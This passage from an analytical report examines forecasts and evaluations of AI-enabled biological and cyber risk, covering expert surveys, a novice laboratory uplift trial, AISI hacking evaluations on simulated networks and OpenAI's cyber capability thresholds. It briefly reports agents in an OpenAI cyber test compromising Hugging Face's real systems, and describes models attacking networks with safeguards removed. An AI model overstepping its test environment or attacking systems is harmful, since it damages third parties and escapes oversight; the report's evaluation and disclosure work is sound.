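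It is also doubtful that the organisers drew the line in the right place. The main tournament did include a question about engineered pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity, which participants debated in writing and in teams. They disagreed openly about how difficult it would be to engineer a virus that lethal. An argument about how a pathogen could kill 1% of humanity is unlikely to be much safer than one about how it could kill 10%. The parts of the debate that Williams reports are harmless, such as how often past epidemics occurred and why an army would want a weapon it cannot aim. But participants arguing about the more extreme outcomes might have gone into more dangerous detail, and the organisers couldn't have known beforehand whether they would.

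As a compromise, the organisers could have used a model like Righetti's and asked each participant for a few intermediate numbers, such as how many people could make a dangerous pathogen, how many of them would try, and how often an attack would spread. Two forecasters whose answers differed a hundredfold could then have seen which of these numbers they disagreed on, without having to explain how anyone might carry out an attack.

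Others have relied on the tournament's forecasts despite the missing reasons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study, treated the forecasts as "the gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, citing the participants' record, exposure to expertise and incentives to do well. But superforecasters have earned their record mostly on short-term questions, and participants never debated the questions about the worst pathogens.

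### Twelve per cent by 2030

News outlets reported a much larger number in 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts for MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

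For weapons and cyberattacks, the average probability of catastrophe was 21% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12% if they took pragmatic precautions. A separate category for AI systems with dangerous capabilities had almost the same figures, 21.5% and 12%.

The 12% figure covers five years, while the 0.3% that the median biosecurity expert gave for 2028 covers one. A yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, so 12% is eight times as high, rather than the 40 times found by comparing the two figures directly. A yearly risk of 1.5% comes to 7.3% over five years.

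The two surveys also asked about very different events. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global loss of privacy. Their weapons category includes malware and autonomous weapons as well as biological weapons, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion before the survey because some of the risks on their list already caused more damage than that every year.

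| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% (median expert) |
| Righetti | A lone attacker causes an epidemic | one year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with AI help |
| Williams | An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | to 2100 | 0.8% (median superforecaster), 3% (median biorisk expert) |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | five years to 2030 | 12% with precautions, 21% without (means) |

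The result also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high estimates can raise substantially. If eight experts say 2% and two say 52%, the median is 2% but the mean is 12%. Only 84 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, so their 12% figure does not represent the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their experts have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned.

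News reports repeated the probability but left out parts of the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", omitting the purely financial and intangible outcomes. MIT News quoted another Axios article that reported a 12% chance from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons. Readers could take this to mean that the two should be added, but Saeri and colleagues say the categories overlap and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could belong in both. The University of Queensland (2026) announced at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. This is true but weaker than the results support, since the experts had put a single category at 21.5%.

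In another survey, the same people gave very different estimates depending on how a disaster was defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave in May and June 2026 for two kinds of AI disaster by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. That was 12 to 62 times the median for a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity, which was 5% if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly.

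Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap between 12% and 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues set a threshold for deaths ten times higher than the epidemic study's, which on its own should have made their figure lower. Some of their experts may have thought AI-enabled mass killing was much more likely than the biosecurity experts did. Readers can't check this from the published averages, because one number covers deaths, money and privacy. Asking for a separate probability of more than a million deaths would have added one question to a long survey, and the answer would have been no more useful to an attacker than the 12%.

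## A trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, and the forecasts made before it

In Righetti's model of lone attackers, AI adds to the risk mainly by raising the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work, which he assumed would rise from about 1% to 11%. In the summer of 2025 he helped Active Site, a research nonprofit, test how much existing AI models helped novices with such work. They put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them AI. On the main measure, the novices with AI did no better than those without it, which surprised most of the 77 people who had forecast the result.

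### Earlier studies scored plans

RAND's 2024 planning exercise had 45 participants with varying experience of biology and language models. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by Peppin and co-authors, teams with a model and the internet did not write significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone.

The review covers three more early studies. In one, students with no scientific training used language models to plan an attack. The researchers warned that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found without a model. OpenAI made that comparison with 100 people and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not say how many people took part. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on all three studies that had a baseline, so they are less independent than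 they look.

Peppin and co-authors concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but also pointed out that nobody had studied whether information from a model helped people with the later, physical stages of the work. An expert can rate a plan highly without knowing whether the person who wrote it could carry out any of it.

In a far more alarming RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but measuring how many more people would succeed with the model than without it requires a laboratory trial with a comparison group.

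### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most of the novices in the Active Site trial were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five basic laboratory tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Three of these were "core" tasks, which the researchers chose because together they resemble the work of making a virus. All the tasks used low-risk materials. The novices had safety training, a goal for each task, equipment and supplies, but had to work out the methods themselves.

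A statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

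An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the study and approved publication. Two of its ten members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. Because the tasks were harmless, the researchers could publish the rules for success and the results for each task, which Anthropic had not done for its 2023 study.

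### Four successes against five

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio U is therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With only five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a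 rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Detecting a doubling reliably would take roughly 250 people in each group.

The trial was still large enough to rule out a big effect. If the true success rate with AI had been above about 13%, a group of 77 would very rarely have had as few as four successes. The trial would almost certainly have detected the effect of an AI model that made a quarter of these novices competent in the laboratory.

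### Smaller signs of help

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was on a core task, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. The gap just missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison is weaker because the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

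The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A modest lead at the start of a task can therefore account for several of the 21.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it deserves less weight than the main measure. The 1.42 estimate is also for a typical task, not for completing all three core tasks. For that, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and Active Site reports this second range as the uplift "for the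 average novice". A factor of 1.32 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to 8.7%, or about two more successes for every hundred novices.

All of these estimates are far below the elevenfold rise that Righetti supposed. This is good evidence that the AI systems of mid-2025 had not reached the higher level of ability that his model is conditional on, so it doesn't refute the model.

### What the forecasters expected

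Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

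The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because people who use a skill every day forget how long it took to learn. But they mainly overestimated the novices' ability rather than the effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' factor of 2. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

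In the institute's earlier survey, experts predicted that AI would succeed on a written virology test years later than it did, while in this one they overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The second mistake may have come partly from the first, because someone who has just learned that AI can outscore virologists will naturally expect it to be a good laboratory coach. Forecasters who find that AI passed tests earlier than they predicted can't just move all their other dates forward by the same amount.

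### How the results changed the forecasts

The 77 forecasters also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own counts, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 kept theirs and nine raised theirs, although its summary says that most lowered them.

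The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled their median estimate of the risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's model may explain why the risk would rise less than fivefold. If novices account for a quarter of the risk beforehand, multiplying their contribution by five and leaving everyone else's unchanged doubles the total. When the forecasters imagined half of the participants succeeding, the median rose to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the July 2025 forecasts for AI that let half of non-experts make an influenza virus.

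After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Even the 2030 figure was lower than the 16% that superforecasters had originally expected for 2025. The forecasters may have overcorrected, since a trial that would probably have missed a doubling is weak evidence for expecting so little from five more years of AI progress. They agreed much more closely the second time, but they had seen one another's forecasts, and that can make people agree whether or not they are right.

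### A condition that came true

This survey is also an unplanned check on the conditional forecast from the institute's first survey. There, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. The second survey took place after AI had done so, yet its median forecast was still 0.3%, and at least three-quarters of respondents put the risk at 1% or less.

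The second survey had different respondents, and a larger share of them were superforecasters. That probably explains little, because superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first survey. The second survey's definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, but that should have made the estimate higher. A better explanation may be that by August 2025 people knew that a model had passed the test, no disaster had followed and developers had added safeguards. The institute could settle the matter by asking the first survey's respondents the question again. Until somebody does, a health ministry should be wary of committing to act on a conditional forecast as soon as the condition is met.

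### Better answers on a computer

In the same month as the trial's results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI greatly improved novices' performance on biology problems solved at a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

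AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract describes them as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of success rates is about 3.5. On the virology test that featured in the forecasts, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts averaged 22%. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

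The uplift appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and the people without AI scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made the task one of reading rather than searching for information. If so, much of AI's help to novices on the other tasks may have been in finding the right source. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the eighth set, so it is weak evidence.

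The abstract reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information, but in the main text this figure counts people who gave "no indication" of difficulty. Some of them may never have run into a safeguard, or may have run into one without mentioning it.

Zhang and colleagues call their publication an attention hazard, because it tells people that AI can substitute for some expertise. They published because hiding the result would have left governments unprepared. They gave combined scores and left out operational detail, so readers learn how much AI helped with these problems but not how to do the biology.

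### Why the studies disagree

| Study | People | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 exercise | 45 | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Answers and code | About 5% without AI, 17% with it |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Finished laboratory work | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it |

Unlike in a computer-based task, a participant in a laboratory who gets a correct answer must still carry it out, and can ruin the sample in the process. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how a competent person uses their hands. Over the eight weeks, the AI users also lost confidence in their tool, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

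Novices are also bad at telling good advice from bad. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the computer-based study, AI models working alone often outscored novices using them.

Some people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill protects the public, and others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer evidence for the second view. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, they went through the participants' chats and notebooks for one core task, which begins with planning that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important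 part of this planning right. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% among people with a workable plan, not the 21% that the original count implied.

Sixty people in the AI group reached this planning stage. If all of them had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted bad advice were likely to be better at the rest of the work. Still, bad advice clearly held the group back, and a developer can correct it in the next model.

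Nine days earlier, the SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued more broadly, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. One of the trial's results supports this argument. The researchers had expected one core task to depend on skills people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices without AI managed it. However, about 95% of participants failed to complete all three core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory.

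Rodriguez and colleagues say that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found in earlier models' advice, and that a new trial could therefore show more uplift. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best public evidence on whether AI helps people in the laboratory concerns models more than a year old.

### Using a proxy task in a timeline claim

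Somebody could now write a timeline claim around the trial. This one has an invented probability:

> There is a 10% chance that, by 31 December 2028, a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models will find that at least 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks, compared with about 5% of novices without it.

The claim specifies the people, the ability, the baseline and the date, but would give an attacker no information about how to make anything. A trial of the original size would detect such a difference more than nine times in ten. Future trials can also be compared with the 2025 result. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Righetti writes that experts had previously disagreed a great deal about what novices could do unaided.

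Step-by-step results are riskier to publish than overall success rates, just as a test score is riskier to publish when developers break it down by topic. This is hard to avoid, because a proxy task that more closely resembles the dangerous work is more informative, but its step-by-step results also reveal more to attackers.

Trials are also slow. This one occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, and notes that adding another model costs little once the participants are there. He also warns that nobody knows whether the trials overstate or understate what AI does outside the laboratory. Many of the novices may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of those who had it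 never gave it a picture of their work. A determined attacker might make better use of AI, but would not have a free, fully stocked laboratory.

The trial tested only a proxy, so what it implies about making a weapon remains a matter of judgement. Participants did not have to get materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. What they made is also generally easier to make than influenza virus. Most of the forecasters thought that success at the core tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make an influenza virus, but that is an opinion, and testing it directly would mean teaching novices to make a dangerous virus. Even a novice who could make one would still have to complete most of the steps of an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers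 have to rely on snapshots of parts of it.

Researchers could test some of the inference safely. They could give a second, harder but still harmless project both to people who completed the core tasks and to people who failed them, and see whether the first group did better. They could also ask trained biologists to attempt the same tasks in the same eight weeks. If nearly all the biologists finished, a 5% success rate among novices would mean that the novices were still far behind. If only a fifth of the biologists finished, the tasks would be a poor measure of who can make a virus, and a low score would be much less reassuring.

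## How the approach of dangerous cyber capabilities was reported

The novice laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and still tested only a stand-in for making a virus. Testing whether AI can break into computers is much easier, because researchers can build an imitation company network, let a model attack it and then delete it. Public statements about AI and hacking have therefore contained more numbers than those about biology, and events have tested some of these statements within months.

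### Progress measured in hours of skilled work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete by themselves. It records or estimates how long each of a set of small cybersecurity tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. With a fixed computing budget, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, "so long as they are similar" to the tasks in the set.

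In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. By May it had tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Suppose somebody wants to know when models will manage tasks eight times as long as they do now, which for Sonnet 4.5 would mean tasks of just over two hours. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so this takes three doublings:

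- At 8 months per doubling, 3 × 8 = 24 months.
- At 4.7 months per doubling, 3 × 4.7 = about 14 months.

Revising the rate shortens the estimate by ten months. The revised estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them moves the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the estimate to between 12 and 15 months. But the calculation assumes that the rate will hold. AISI warned that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", and two models had already broken the trend when it published the figure.

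The calculation also assumes that nobody spends more on each attempt. AISI capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it could compare old models with new ones. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, when Lyptus gave one model five times as many tokens, the length of task it completed successfully half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus' rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker who spends more per attempt could therefore be well ahead of the published trend.

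AISI has the least data on the longest tasks, which matter most. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer show the model's limit.

### Longer tasks and greater harm

A cyberattack that takes eight hours may do no more damage than one that takes an hour. The damage depends on who attacks, what they attack, whether anyone notices, and how quickly the victim recovers. AISI therefore wrote that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold, or how well AI's cyber abilities would work against defended systems.

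Shorter accounts left some of this out. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology), did limit the 8-month figure to "the duration of some cyber tasks". But The Decoder's headline referred to "offensive cyber capabilities" instead of the length of tasks, and a reader could easily take that to mean that attacks were becoming twice as damaging every six months.

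In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*). A month earlier, AISI had used similar words to describe how quickly task length had doubled, "on the order of months, not years", but a quantity can double that quickly and still be years away from a dangerous level.

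Nobody can score the Five Eyes warning for accuracy, because it gives no probability and no definite event. It was still useful, because the officials advised people to patch software quickly and keep systems off the internet unless they need to be on it, which is sensible whatever the date. The American cyber defence agency, which co-signed the statement, had recently cut the deadline for officials to deal with serious flaws to three days. A vague date is less useful to a health ministry, which may have to spend years and a great deal of money on vaccine capacity it might not need.

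### Two simulated networks

AISI also tests models on whole simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. In May, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

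The improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five. The newer version also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished that network before.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, which has only about 20 computers. No security staff defend it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks if given a way in, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

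In December AISI described a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although it had earlier achieved the best result in an AISI comparison on The Last Ones. That network was weakly defended, and success on it was a poor guide to how the model would perform against stronger security.

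CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that AISI was surprised too, because progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards.

AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is right about the models' ability in one respect, since a larger budget or a human guide could have improved their results. It would be wrong about how the models would do against real companies, because they ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results were not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's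 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI has capability thresholds for hacking as well as for biology, and its wording about them changed quickly.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but models should cross it "in the near future" |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, without "definitive evidence" that it was |
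| 7 August 2026 | Astra | "cannot rule out" Critical |
| 18 August 2026 | Astra | "preliminary evidence" that it "may meet" Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | "We now believe Astra meets" Critical |

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) listed three tests of the relevant skills and described passing all of them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI added the safeguards for High as a precaution. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'", Fortune (2026) reported. His statement presented the precaution as a finding. In biology, mostly journalists had done this.

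A model meets the definition of Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used slightly firmer wording. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the definite verdict 25 days after the first announcement.

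OpenAI could reach a firm verdict on hacking much faster than on biology, where it was still only "treating" its models as High more than six months after it first did so. This was because it could test the dangerous hacking ability itself, while the equivalent test in biology would mean making a weapon, which biologists cannot ethically do. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and operating system and supervised without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working attacks. The first browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the copy they had tested lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the version people use.

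The verdict is still open to dispute, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and OpenAI has given no measurable standard for "hardened". Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The challenges were grouped by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. If experts misjudge what an AI model will find difficult, the hours a task takes a human are also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model.

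AISI's December result supports OpenAI's verdict, particularly on the second part of the definition, because the models were given only a goal and worked out how to reach it themselves. The result also came from a government body. No comparable outside check exists for Anthropic's judgement that its models have CB-1 capabilities.

### What the public got and what vetted users got

OpenAI published the definition of Critical, Astra's test scores, the kinds of software Astra had attacked and how many hours the attacks took. It withheld product names, configurations and how the attacks worked, because the flaws might still be unpatched. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to give verified defenders this access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

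The Astra system card reports that, with standard access, the model completed 2.4% of requests to show that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide what to fix first. The figures let readers distinguish what the model can do from what an ordinary customer gets, which Amodei's "substantial risk" did not. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and neither shows how to get round the safeguards.

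Restricted access matters less once anyone can download a comparable model. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Adding four to seven months to Astra's release date gives January to April 2027. This would estimate when the ability becomes available without safeguards, and an attacker would learn only a date from it. The estimate is rough because AISI warned that the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

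### Why a software flaw can be published later

OpenAI and Irregular both told the software's maintainers about the flaws that Astra found. They used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainers time to fix it before publishing the details. OpenAI also had Astra write the reports and draft the patches.

The secrecy can end once people have installed the fix, because the details are then of little use to an attacker and can help other programmers avoid the same mistake. People who install fixes slowly remain exposed, so Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to take offline any systems they cannot patch.

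Biology rarely has anyone who can quickly issue a fix, as a software maintainer can. A new vaccine or drug may take years to reach people, so details about how to make a pathogen more dangerous may stay dangerous for decades, and publishing them after a fixed delay would be a mistake. The botulinum toxin was an exception because its supposed danger depended on whether antitoxins worked, which laboratories could test within months. Keim's suggestion to set a release date for the sequence would have worked much like coordinated disclosure, with the antitoxin researchers as the maintainers.

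OpenAI already treats cyber and biological risks differently. In the Astra card, it named the cyber catastrophes it plans for, such as an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. It considered its three detailed biological scenarios information hazards, so it showed them only to selected outsiders. This seems right, because criminals already know that banks have money, whereas a list of the pathogens that most worry experts would draw attackers' attention to those pathogens.

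### What biology can borrow

Full tests in simulation will not carry over to biology any time soon. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a run of Zero Energy, so twelve runs would cost about $2,000. The network took five months to build, but AISI can reuse it for the next model. The novice trial took eight weeks of laboratory work for each participant, and repeating it would require new novices.

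Cyber tests have their own weaknesses. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the December result is not an estimate of uplift. AI agents being tested can also affect systems outside the simulation. In 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised the systems of the company Hugging Face.

Actual attacks are common in cyberspace, so forecasters there can learn more from them than biologists can. The Straits Times' report mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. With enough such cases, forecasters could find out within a few years whether they had been too alarmed, although they would still have to work out how much the AI contributed. As the research organisation Epoch AI reported, sceptics of the Mythos warnings have already tried a version of this check, pointing out that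 GPT-5.5 was about as capable on several tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. That is a fair argument against anyone who predicted an immediate disaster, but it reveals little about what the models can do, since safeguards or a lack of determined attackers could also explain why none occurred.

Biologists can copy the way AISI states its results. The example about Sonnet 4.5 gives the model, the reliability, the budget, the human comparison and the kind of task in one sentence. AISI's biology findings reached the public in a less useful form. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for some difficult laboratory work as the internet alone did. Giving both percentages and the number of people who tried would have shown the absolute size of the increase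 without helping anyone do the work.

Developers can also publish threshold scores for harmless biology tests, as OpenAI did in the Astra card. The card lists four proxy tasks for OpenAI's Critical level in biology, each with a score that would suggest a model was approaching that level. Astra fell short on all four. OpenAI cautioned that the scores were hard to set and might change, but outsiders can now see how far a model is from them. Anthropic has not made this possible for CB-2.

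Finally, companies can update their warnings about biology repeatedly, as OpenAI did for Astra in August. OpenAI made three announcements, each worded to reflect a different strength of evidence. The last outlined what Astra's attacks had achieved but withheld the details someone would need to repeat them. Updates would have to be further apart in biology, where a single trial can take a year. But a company that says it "cannot rule out" an ability could at least give a date by which it will report again.

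## What developers should publish, and what the law requires

A company that regularly reports how close its models are to a biological threshold has to choose which details to include. Two groups published guidelines for this in 2025. One, an industry body, was mainly concerned that reports might help attackers, while the other, a group of researchers outside the companies, was more concerned that readers could not judge the tests. California, New York and the European Union have made some of this reporting compulsory.

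### The industry's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three groups. Eleven kinds are for the public, including the research question, participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations.

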